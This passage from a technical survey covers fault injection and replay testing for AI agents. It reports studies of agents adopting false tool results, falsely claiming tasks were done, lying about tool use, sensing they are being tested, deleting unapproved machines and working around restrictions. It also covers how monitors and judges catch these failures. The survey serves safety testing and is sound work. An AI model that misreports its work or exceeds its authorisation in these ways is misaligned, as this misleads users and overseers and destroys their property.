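- **First use ($T_S$):** the first message or action after $T_F$ that depends on the affected fact. Correct and incorrect uses both count, but a call that only looks the fact up does not.

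The order of the last two gives three conditions:

| Order | Condition | In the airline example |
|---|---|---|
| $T_E < T_S$ | Evidence before use | The agent reads the unchanged reservation, then tells the user about the flight |
| $T_S < T_E < \infty$ | Evidence after use | The agent tells the user about the flight, then reads the reservation |
| $T_E = \infty$ | No evidence | The agent never reads the reservation again |

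An agent "adopts" the fault if it treats the false information as true at least once. It does not adopt the fault if it only repeats a doubtful value to check it.

Counterevidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the false reply, concern the same record and request, and be enough to reveal the contradiction without knowledge that only the tester has. In the benchmark's online shop, for example, a product page that lists the available options contradicts a wrong option in an order only if the agent can also tell which version of the product the customer bought.

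### Design

The benchmark uses retail and airline tasks and four types of fault:

- a return flight with a date that is too early;
- a wrong payment type;
- a wrong option for an ordered item, such as a different colour;
- a suppressed update that the tool reports as successful.

Each type has 30 cases. He and colleagues accepted a case only if they could show a sequence of ordinary tool calls that would expose the contradiction before first use. "No evidence" therefore means that the agent did not obtain evidence it could have obtained. Five agents with different models but the same scaffold attempted the cases. Each agent attempted a case only if it had first solved the task without a fault. This produced 1,191 runs with a fault. The main results use each agent's first run on each case.

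Three people independently labelled 120 runs, and a fourth settled their disagreements. The main results rely on automatic labels, which matched the human ones on adoption in 111 of 120 runs and on the order of events in 66 of 70. Errors at this rate could shift the counts by a few runs but would not change the overall pattern.

### What 101 false claims show

The suppressed update produced 141 evaluable runs, and the agents adopted the false claim in 101 of them (72%). In 57 of the 141 runs, the counterevidence came before the agent could first use the claim, and the agents adopted it in 17 of those (30%). They adopted it in all of the other 84 runs, where the counterevidence arrived only after first use (27 runs) or never (57 runs). The agents therefore went against evidence they already had in 30% of the runs where they had it, not in 72% of all runs.

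The published percentages for each agent convert to these counts:

| Agent's model | Runs | Evidence before use | Evidence after use | No evidence | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 | 18 or 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 | 26 or 27 |

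DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both have a 100% adoption rate, but for different reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never reread the reservation, so its score doesn't show how it treats a contradiction. GPT-5.6 Terra usually reread it, but too late. At least 13 of the 17 runs in which an agent overrode visible evidence came from DeepSeek-Flash, so the 30% mostly reflects that model's behavior.

The agents also depended on a cue in the interface that led them to reread the reservation. He and colleagues compared runs with and without the cue in 115 matched pairs, using four of the five agents. Without it, the number of runs with a reread fell from 61 to 18, and the number with a reread before first use fell from 54 to zero. Adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115. The models were the same in both conditions, so an adoption rate measured with one tool interface may not apply to another.

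Runs with and without early evidence differ in other ways too, since an agent that checks early may be more careful in general. In a separate comparison, He and colleagues altered the stored record to agree with the false claim, and adoption rose from 47 of the 56 pairs to all 56. The contradiction in the original record had therefore probably stopped the agents from adopting the claim in the other nine.

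"Evidence before use" is also a weaker condition than it sounds, because it only means that the text was in the context. When the return date was wrong, the same reply showed an outbound flight after the return, yet the agents adopted the wrong date in all 149 runs. They adopted the wrong payment type in 89 of 150 runs, although the same reply included a payment ID that identified the right one. To notice that the dates were impossible, the agent had to make an inference that nobody had asked for, whereas the unchanged reservation answers the question directly.

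The condition can change even when the same agent repeats the same case, as it did in 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs, so a tester has to establish the order of events separately for each run.

### Three causes and their repairs

A forbidden effect is a safety failure whether or not the agent could have noticed the fault, just as it is when a rule is lost in compaction. The order of events matters for the repair, which depends on whether the agent failed to check, the scaffold gave it no reason to check, or it checked and continued anyway.

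#### The agent did not look

An agent that does not look for evidence of a fault needs a required check. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose tools changed without notice. In one case, a calendar service renamed its participants field from `attendees` to `guests`. An agent that had used the old name earlier used it again. The service accepted the request and stored an event with no participants. In almost every such failure, the agent told the user that the task was done.

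Announcing that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch raised it to 91%. When agents wrote the old form and then read the result back, they corrected the error in 94 of 97 runs. This approach took 6.5 model calls per task, compared with 2.9 for an agent whose experience was still valid.

*Done Is Not Correct* (2026), a study of agents that produce computer-aided designs, reports a similar improvement. False claims of completion fell from 22 to 5 of 156 attempts when agents had to measure the design before declaring it finished. The agents also declared it finished less often, in 81% of attempts instead of 98%.

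A required check has to come at the right time. An agent that reads back a calendar entry can still fix it, but one that reads a log after sending an email can't unsend it. Before an irreversible action, the agent must check the facts it relies on. A check can also come too early, as with the late payments that agents looked for and did not find. In a stress test in *Incident-Arena* (2026), an outside process broke a database again about once a second, so no repair could last. The agents reported a successful repair in 11 of 17 runs, each time after a test write succeeded within the one-second gap.

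#### The scaffold gave no reason to look

Better tool output can help an agent that has no reason to suspect a fault. When Xu and colleagues made every write return the stored object, success rose from 45% to 79%, even though the agent was not told to check.

Some tools don't give the agent the evidence it would need. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, describes an archive search that returned at most 20 documents and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched. An agent with no other access to the archive can't discover the missing 4,752. When such outputs were replaced with versions that disclosed the limits, agents' rate of unsupported claims fell by 62 to 92 percentage points for search coverage, result counts and estimated values. Those versions also included instructions on how to treat the results, so disclosure may not explain the whole drop.

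He and colleagues would exclude the archive search from their benchmark because the agent could not discover the truth through any ordinary call. A safety test should include such cases, since users will encounter them, but count them as defects of the tool. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour, applies the same principle to honesty. Relying on a corrupted reply that the agent had no way to recognise is not enough on its own to count as deception.

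#### The agent looked and carried on

More evidence will not help an agent that ignores the evidence it already has. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, 77 runs failed even though each write returned the stored object. In 59 of those runs, the returned object showed the wrong result and the agent did not try again.

The same thing happens without injected faults. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, something in the trace contradicted the error before the failure. The agents never mentioned it in 41 of these runs, acknowledged it but continued unchanged in 19, and acted on it in only seven. These counts don't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the sample contains only failures. Runs in which the agent noticed a contradiction and recovered would probably have succeeded and been left out.

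Agents can accept a false tool result even when they already know the right answer. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing facts in web search results with plausible false ones. Averaged over 14 models, agents adopted the false answer 68% of the time. The paper cautions that "adoption rate alone does not establish overreliance", because people give agents tools to supply information the model lacks. When it counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly without the tool, the average rate was still 56%. This second measure works for public facts, but a model has no prior knowledge of something like a customer's reservation. In those cases, a better guide to whether the agent could have noticed the fault is whether evidence of it arrived during the run.

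A notice from the scaffold can help if it also tells the agent what to do. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that checks tool results against simple rules, such as "a price is positive". When a result breaks a rule, the program attaches a notice that names the rule and lists other tools the agent could try. With these notices, completion on ToolMaze tasks with silent faults rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. In later controls, removing the list of tools eliminated the gain, whereas a general caution with the list worked as well as a precise diagnosis. Most runs still failed, so it is safer for the scaffold to block a dangerous call until the record and the claim agree.

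Testers can hide all of these problems by writing the agent's history themselves. When Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own earlier task with a handwritten one that included a check of the result, agents copied the check. The share of runs in which they read back the stored result after their first write rose from 30% to 84%, and the success rate rose from 46% to 88%. In branching replay, the steps before the injection point should therefore come from a real run by the agent being tested.

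### Corrections that leave the effect in place

An agent that learns the truth late may still correct itself. In the suppressed-update runs, 26 of the 27 agents that received the evidence after first use no longer endorsed the false claim at the end, while 14 of the 17 that had the evidence before first use still endorsed it. Agents that spoke before checking would therefore score better on a test that measured only their final position. Late correction was less common with wrong item options, where 20 of the 32 agents that adopted the fault and received late evidence still endorsed it at the end.

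He et al. distinguish preventing an error, revising a belief and repairing an effect. Suppose the airline agent tells the customer that the flight has moved to Friday, cancels Thursday's hotel room, and then discovers that the flight is still on Thursday. It can apologise and state the correct date, but the customer still has no room. The benchmark records what the agent last said about the false claim, not whether it undid any actions, so "26 of 27" measures how often the agent revised its belief. A safety oracle should count the cancellation when it happens and record separately whether the agent restored the booking.

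### Automated judges of traces

Reading traces by hand is slow, so testers often give them to a language model. He and colleagues compared several automated methods with their human labels. One adapted the method that *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) introduced for finding the critical step in a failed run. It checks each step against a set of constraints and passes the log of violations to a language-model judge.

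The adapted method found 82% of the adoptions when given a description of how each fault could be contradicted. However, it located the agent's first step that relied on the false information in only 45 of 88 runs (51%). Without locating that step, a judge can't determine whether the evidence came before it. The method also reported adoption in 16 of 30 runs where the agent encountered the fault and resisted it, apparently because it detected the fault and attributed it to the agent.

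The judge's errors also depended on whether and when evidence of the fault appeared. It found 93% of adoptions when the evidence came before use and 90% when it came after, but only 9% when it never came, probably because nothing in such a trace looks wrong. If these rates applied to the 101 adopted suppressed updates, the judge would find about 45 of them. Evidence would then appear to come before use in about 35% of cases instead of 17%, and a developer might retrain the model when the more common problem was that it never checked.

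A judge, like an agent, needs evidence to notice a fault. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, put one error into each of 416 copies of correct runs by medical-records agents. The errors included tenfold overdoses and skipped laboratory checks. When six judges saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and flagged the faulty ones no more often. When they saw the whole trace, they flagged faulty runs 75 percentage points more often than correct ones. Most of the improvement came from seeing the agent's tool calls and the replies to them. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it made misreported clinical values harder to catch.

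In 9 of the 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge also acknowledged in its explanation that the reported value conflicted with the patient's record, but ignored the conflict. A judge that reads only a misleading tool output is misled too. In Jeffries's experiment, three judges each accepted all 30 false answers about search coverage, result counts and estimates when the tool output was worded misleadingly, and rejected all 30 when it stated its limits.

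Good results on injected faults may not carry over to natural ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time and so cannot compare a claim with earlier evidence. It located 66% of injected errors but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 located 48% of injected errors and 55% of natural ones. Injecting an error can leave recognisable wording, which a judge may learn to detect instead of checking the facts. But part of the gap may come from differences between the tasks, since all the coding failures in the benchmark were injected and most of the failures in general agent tasks were natural.

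A tester who injected the fault can leave the judge much less to decide. The injection log records when the false reply arrived, and a program can often find the later tool result that contradicts it, so the judge only has to decide when the agent first used the fact. Judges also agree more often on narrow questions with a known answer. Two judges used by Kaynar and colleagues agreed on 94% of runs when they compared the final answer with the truth, but on only 67% when they classified the agent's behaviour.

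Judges are least useful for rare failures. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. Forbidden effects should be rare in a good agent, so the tester should first check the environment for them, then use the judge to help explain any that turn up.

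## Replaying real conversations before release: OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

Deployment Simulation is OpenAI's method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave after release. Although it injects no faults, it is relevant to fault injection because it uses branching replay on a very large scale, and because OpenAI has compared its forecasts with the released models' actual behaviour. The comparisons show how well replayed conversations predict real behaviour, and how much harder replay becomes when an agent uses tools.

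### How the method works

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The part that remains is the prefix.
2. Have the candidate model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
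4. Count the known kinds, with a language model as the grader. The share of bad responses is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The method regenerates only one response per conversation, because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

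### Forecasts and outcomes

Williams and colleagues compared the method, on nine kinds of disallowed content, with a baseline called Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the baseline did so in 7 (54%).

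The simulation's lead over the baseline is smaller across all 27 comparisons, where it was right 20 times and the baseline 16. Among the 14 smaller changes, the baseline was slightly ahead, 9 to 8, and a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot. Of the baseline's six misses on the 13 larger changes, three were in one category, extremism, where the challenging prompts drew no unsafe response from any model, so the baseline predicted no change. Nine of those 13 cases were retrospective. The team made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the outcomes, although it revised them after the model's release.

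The size of the rates is a harder test. The table gives four of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast a steep fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

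Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the real rate, and the median error was a factor of about 1.5. The other five forecasts were all too low, which is more dangerous in a safety test than being too high. The registered statistical test found no overall advantage for the simulation over simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. That assumption gave a better forecast in 9 of the 20 categories. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

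Williams and colleagues then separated two sources of error. Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate of a behaviour when model $X$ answers prefixes from model $Y$'s conversations, and $r(X)$ the real rate for model $X$. Then:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right compares GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations with GPT-5.4 in real use, so it measures how faithfully the replay software reproduces the product. The second measures the effect of using an older model's conversations. The two can partly cancel. For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the replay software, and with perfect software the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that the replay used a different sampling pipeline from ChatGPT's, a problem it has since fixed.

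Replaying a sample of conversations is likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives one in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate the method could be expected to measure in its experiments. Rare tool faults also appear in a replay only as often as they do in real use, which is a good reason to inject them deliberately.

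### Whether models recognise the replay

A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would with real users, or it may take more risks because it believes nothing is real. Williams and colleagues looked for such suspicions in GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model classified each conversation as real use or a test. Monitors also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements that this was an alignment test and for any reasoning about oversight, such as how someone would grade the answer.

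| Conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| SWE-Bench (coding tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The classifier recognised nearly every conventional test, often by its format, such as a request to produce a file called `solution.py`, but it could hardly distinguish replayed conversations from real ones. This is strong evidence that replays of ordinary chat are realistic, though later results were less reassuring for agents working with simulated tools.

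### Public conversations from WildChat

Because outside testers can't use OpenAI's private logs, Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to share their chats. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Hiding the chain of thought from the grader, as an outsider would have to, raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be chance.

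In a follow-up, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. They report that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, which include those six. A few extreme errors probably account for most of it. It is still believable that errors were larger in these categories, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages, and few resembled an agent's work. Outsiders who want to test agents this way need public traces that include tool calls.

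### When an agent leaves the recorded trace

In a plain chat, the next response depends only on the text before it. An agent's next response may involve dozens of tool calls, and a recorded trace contains replies only to the calls the original model made. If the original model listed the files in one folder and the new model tries to list those in another, the trace has no reply to that call. From that point on, the tester has to rebuild the files, accounts and services, or simulate their replies.

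Williams and colleagues ruled out live tools, because an unreleased model could leak data or damage systems during the very test meant to forecast such harm. They had another language model write the tool replies instead, and tried this on about 120,000 traces of OpenAI employees using Codex. The simulator could draw on four sources:

- the original trace, so that an identical call could get the identical reply;
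- a copy of the codebase as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands;
- a database of calls and replies from other conversations;
- read-only access to network services.

The first source also lets the simulator reproduce errors from the original run, such as a brief service failure. The team considers this important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. The method therefore replays some real faults, although it does not inject any.

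To measure realism, the team showed GPT-5.4 two endings to the same trace, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. With a perfect simulator, it would choose the simulated ending 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra sources and 49.5% when the simulator had all four.

This test measures whether replies look plausible, not whether they are correct. Read-only access can't show whether a write would have succeeded. A simulator could return a message that a file was deleted when the real permissions would have blocked the call, and the judge would have no evidence of the error. GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, and the team tuned the prompts for both roles over eight rounds. A different judge might have found differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

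Comparing behaviour is a better check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own internal traces with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the original traffic. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports a rough check on a new model. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored real internal use. But some of the prefixes came from an almost finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on an older model.

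For the next release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The replay also exposed a weakness in the method, because Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic.

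OpenAI points out that the original traffic came from a mix of models. It relies more on a realism test in which the judge mistook Astra's replay for the real run 42.6% of the time. But the judge only read finished traces, while Astra could make a call and notice that the reply didn't fit. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags after excluding every task in which either model mentioned a test. That is reassuring about suspicions the models wrote down, but unwritten ones could remain, since OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did.

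### Adding a fault to a replay

An incident in the GPT-5.6 system card shows what changes when a tester adds a fault. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking and killed their active processes. It later acknowledged that it might have destroyed unsaved work.

To test whether a truncated list of machines makes this kind of substitution more likely, a tester could take a recorded trace, remove the three names from the list, and let a new model continue.

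#### An old model's prefix

An older model wrote the steps before the list appeared. The new model might have asked the user where the machines were, or recorded their ID numbers, and so might never have reached this situation. It may also copy habits from steps it did not write, as agents did when Xu and colleagues gave them a handwritten task that included a check. The worst prefix error of about 2.5 for GPT-5.4 is encouraging, but it comes from chats, where the user wrote much of the prefix. The old model writes far more of the prefix in a long agent run.

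The remedy is to generate a fresh trace by starting the new model at the user's first message, in a restored environment, and injecting the fault when the model first requests the list. The tester therefore has to define the injection point as an event rather than a step number, and should also report how many runs never reach it. If the new model requests the list in only one run in ten, a high rate of wrong deletions after a truncated list will affect far fewer users than the rate suggests.

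Older prefixes are still useful for testing how a model recovers from another model's mistakes, which it may need to do when a developer switches models mid-project. This doesn't measure how often the new model makes mistakes on its own.

#### A fault that looks like a test

A list of machines that omits exactly the three the user named may look staged. Even realistic faults can look staged to a model. In the discussion below *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the forum post that announced the research, a reader asked what makes models mention evaluation during a replay. Someone replied that tool errors and unexpected file changes do, and that this seems to happen in both real and simulated use. The same person suggested that chat replays without simulated tools contain fewer such surprises, which would explain why models mentioned tests less often in replay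 than in real use.

If that reply is right, some suspicion after a fault is part of normal behaviour, and a tester should try to eliminate only the extra suspicion that the test set-up causes. The tester can estimate this extra suspicion by comparing replays with real traces from the same model in which the same fault occurred naturally. Choosing faults from incident reports also helps here, since a familiar fault is less likely to look staged.

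Results can also be hard to interpret when an agent suspects that its environment is simulated. UK AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges, and Astra attacked simulated open-source projects that were outside the task. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. The institute could not yet determine how much this influenced Astra's actions. If Astra attacked only because it had recognized the simulation, the result would be much weaker evidence about real use. But the institute notes that models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their task. An agent's belief that nothing is real therefore doesn't make its actions safe.

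#### Simulator errors

After receiving the truncated list, the agent may search for the missing machines in another part of the system. The original model never searched there, so the trace contains no reply to that search. If the simulator wrongly guesses "not found", the agent has received two faults, and the tester knows about only one. If the agent then chooses other machines without asking, that is still a safety failure. But the rate of such failures no longer measures the effect of the truncated list alone, because a real system would have returned the missing names on the second search.

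Restoring a snapshot of the environment avoids most of these guesses. For this test, the snapshot needs a working delete command and a small set of disposable machines with realistic names and running processes. The oracle can then check whether those machines still exist. When a language model simulates the deletion by writing "deleted", no machine changes, so the oracle has to rely on the calls in the trace. Outside services such as email or banking are harder to snapshot, so the tester needs a mock service that keeps its own records.

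The other remedy is to run unperturbed replays, which keep the full list. Like ReplayRCA's placebo runs, they follow the same process without the change. Subtracting their rate of wrong deletions from the rate in the perturbed replays removes the contribution of simulator errors that affect both groups equally.

The subtraction doesn't remove every simulator error, because the fault leads the agent away from the recorded trace. With the full list, the agent probably deletes the named machines with calls much like the original ones. With the truncated list, it searches in new places, and the simulator has to invent more replies. Some of the simulator's errors would then look like effects of the fault. A tester can check for this by logging whether each reply came from the recording, the snapshot or the simulator's guess. If the wrong deletions mostly follow guessed replies, the tester should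 repeat those runs with a fuller snapshot before drawing any conclusion about the agent.

A replay of the original model on its own trace, with no fault, is worth running even earlier. If the model deletes the wrong machines far more often in replay than it did in real use, the set-up needs repair. This comparison showed that the largest GPT-5.4 errors came from OpenAI's replay software.

### Failures that became new tests

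A good replay still depends on knowing which failures to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that pre-release evaluations had not captured. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In some runs, each step looked acceptable on its own, but the combined result was something nobody would have approved.

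OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new adversarial evaluations. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. This agrees with the experiments on rules buried in long histories and suggests that a test of a standing rule should last as long as the work the agent will do.

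An incident of this kind gives a tester the parts of a branching replay that are hardest to invent: a plausible task, the point where the run went wrong, and a forbidden effect for the oracle to count. The tester can then vary the conditions around that point, for example by removing an instruction from the history or delaying a permission check's reply.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and it warns that a replay may not repeat the original action because of randomness and an imperfectly rebuilt environment.

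A tester should therefore count only the runs in which the model attempts something the safeguard should stop, and replay the same cases with the old safeguards for comparison. Fixed-output replay can test the monitor more directly. The tester gives the monitor the original recorded run, which certainly contains the misaligned action, and checks whether it raises an alert before that action takes effect.

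## How much of the space of faults a test campaign reaches

Even with a realistic list of faults and a faithful replay, a tester cannot test every combination of faults. Suppose a recorded trace has 40 injection points and the tester has six types of fault. There are then 40 × 6 = 240 single faults to test. For two faults at different points, there are 780 pairs of points and 36 combinations of types for each pair, or 28,080 tests. Combinations of three faults require more than two million tests. At 60 runs per test, the single faults would take 14,400 runs and the pairs almost 1.7 million.

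These counts apply to one trace. A live agent often takes different steps after the first fault, so the call chosen for the second fault may never happen. The next run of the same task may have 25 injection points or 70. A claim to have covered 80% of the faults therefore means little unless the tester explains which faults were counted in the total.

### What a clean result rules out

If a failure occurs in a share $p$ of runs, the chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

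$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The same equation gives the number of runs needed to find a rare failure. If a failure occurs on average once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs 2,995 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

In Chen's ConstraintRot experiments, GLM-5.1 broke no rule in 27 episodes after compaction, which puts the bound at 10.5%.

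Even 10.5% is too low, because the 27 episodes were nine tasks run three times each. Runs of the same task share a rule, a history and a final request, so they tend to end the same way. If each task has $m$ runs and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the number of independent runs they are worth is roughly:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With no correlation, GLM's 27 episodes count as 27. With perfect correlation they count as nine, and the bound rises to 28%.

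Repeating the same tasks more times doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an agent always fails on 5% of its tasks and never on the rest. Ten tasks chosen at random have a 60% chance of including none of the bad ones, whether the tester runs each task once or 300 times. With 300 runs of each, the tester could report 3,000 clean runs and an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, for an agent that fails on one task in 20. Once there are enough repetitions to show how much results vary on a single task, running new tasks is more useful than repeating old ones.

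The bound also limits what random selection of faults can achieve. If 300 randomly chosen pairs cause no failure, up to 1% of the 28,080 pairs, or about 280, could still be harmful. Finding them would require some idea of which pairs are more likely to cause failures.

### How few events real failures need

Failures in conventional software seldom need long chains of events. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) studied 198 randomly selected user-reported failures in five distributed data systems, including Cassandra and Redis. One event was enough to trigger 23% of the failures, two were enough for 73%, and three were enough for 90%. The study probably undercounts long chains, because they are harder to diagnose and report.

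Many of these events were ordinary operations. Starting a service was necessary for 58% of the failures and a client write for 32%, but an unreachable machine for only 24%. Order mattered in 88% of the failures that required more than one event. In one Hadoop file system failure, a user uploads a block of data and appends to it, and then a second machine joins. The append changes the block's version number, but a queue keeps the old number. The first machine therefore does not copy the block to the second, and the data remains on one machine.

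An agent can reach a dangerous state in a similar way, such as when a user states a rule, the history grows until it triggers compaction, and the user then writes "Keep going". A tester may therefore learn more by combining one fault with various ordinary events than by combining two faults.

Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. Mishandled errors were involved in 92% of these, the figure Basiri and colleagues cite, but in only 25% of the others. Yuan and colleagues judge that simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed 58% of the catastrophic failures. They suggest starting from each error handler and working back to a test that reaches it.

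This advice suits agent scaffolds well. A developer can list every place where the code handles a failed permission check, a timeout or an unreadable model reply, and test each one by fixed-output replay. The list will be much shorter than 28,080 pairs, but it covers only the scaffold, since a model has no error handlers to list.

### Lineage-driven fault injection

In *Lineage-driven Fault Injection*, Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein (2015) start from a successful run. They trace the lineage of its outcome, meaning all the messages and computations that contributed to it, and then look for combinations of faults that would break every path to that outcome. They don't need to test combinations that leave at least one path intact.

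A doctoral thesis by the first of these researchers, Alvaro (2015), in *Data-centric Programming for Distributed Systems*, explains the reasoning with a simple broadcast. Computer A sends a message to computers B and C, and C passes it on to B. The good outcome is that B has the message. B can receive it directly from A at step 1, or through C, which receives it at step 1 and forwards it at step 2. Let $O_{AB1}$ mean that the message from A to B at step 1 is lost, and so on. B goes without the message only if:

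$$O_{AB1} \land (O_{AC1} \lor O_{CB2})$$

The first term breaks the direct path. The second breaks the path through C, which either of two losses is enough to do. These three losses can combine in eight ways, and B still gets the message in five of them. Only two of the other three combinations are worth testing, because the remaining one includes a loss that isn't needed to stop the message.

Molly, the prototype, passes such formulas to a standard logic solver and runs the program with the faults the solver returns. The program may survive by a path that the first run didn't use. In one version of the broadcast, for example, A resends the message if no acknowledgement arrives. Molly adds this path to the formula and searches for faults that would break it too. It stops when a run violates the specification or when no combination of faults remains within the tester's limits, such as one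 crash and no lost messages after step 4.

The thesis compares Molly with random injection on programs that contain bugs. The last column is an average over 25 trials:

| Program | Possible fault combinations | Runs until Molly found the bug | Runs with random injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic broadcast | 262,000 | 5 | 116 |
| Three-phase commit | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 55 | 41 |
| Kafka replication | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 38 | 1,183 |

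Random injection needed slightly fewer runs than Molly for three-phase commit, so a huge number of combinations doesn't by itself make a bug hard to find. Molly had the largest advantage on a bug in Kafka, a message queue that keeps copies of each write on several machines. The bug needs two kinds of fault in the right order. Two of three machines lose contact, and the third confirms a write on its own and then crashes with the only copy.

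Molly can also finish its search. It covered 8 × 10¹⁸ combinations of faults for a correct broadcast program in 11 runs, because each run revealed so many redundant paths. Across 14 systems, it found critical bugs in seven and showed that the other seven had none within the limits. Because Molly delivers messages in a fixed order, that guarantee would not cover timing problems such as the late payments that led agents to charge a customer twice.

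The Kafka bug and the flaws in the commit protocols were already known, so these results are better evidence of Molly's speed than of its ability to find new bugs.

### App Boot at Netflix

The evidence about new bugs comes from Netflix. *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues, 2016) describes how the method was adapted to live customer requests there. Molly needs programs written in a special language and the ability to repeat a run, and Netflix had neither. The team replaced detailed lineage with call graphs, which record the services that took part in answering a request. They could not replay a request, so they waited for another that would probably use the same services.

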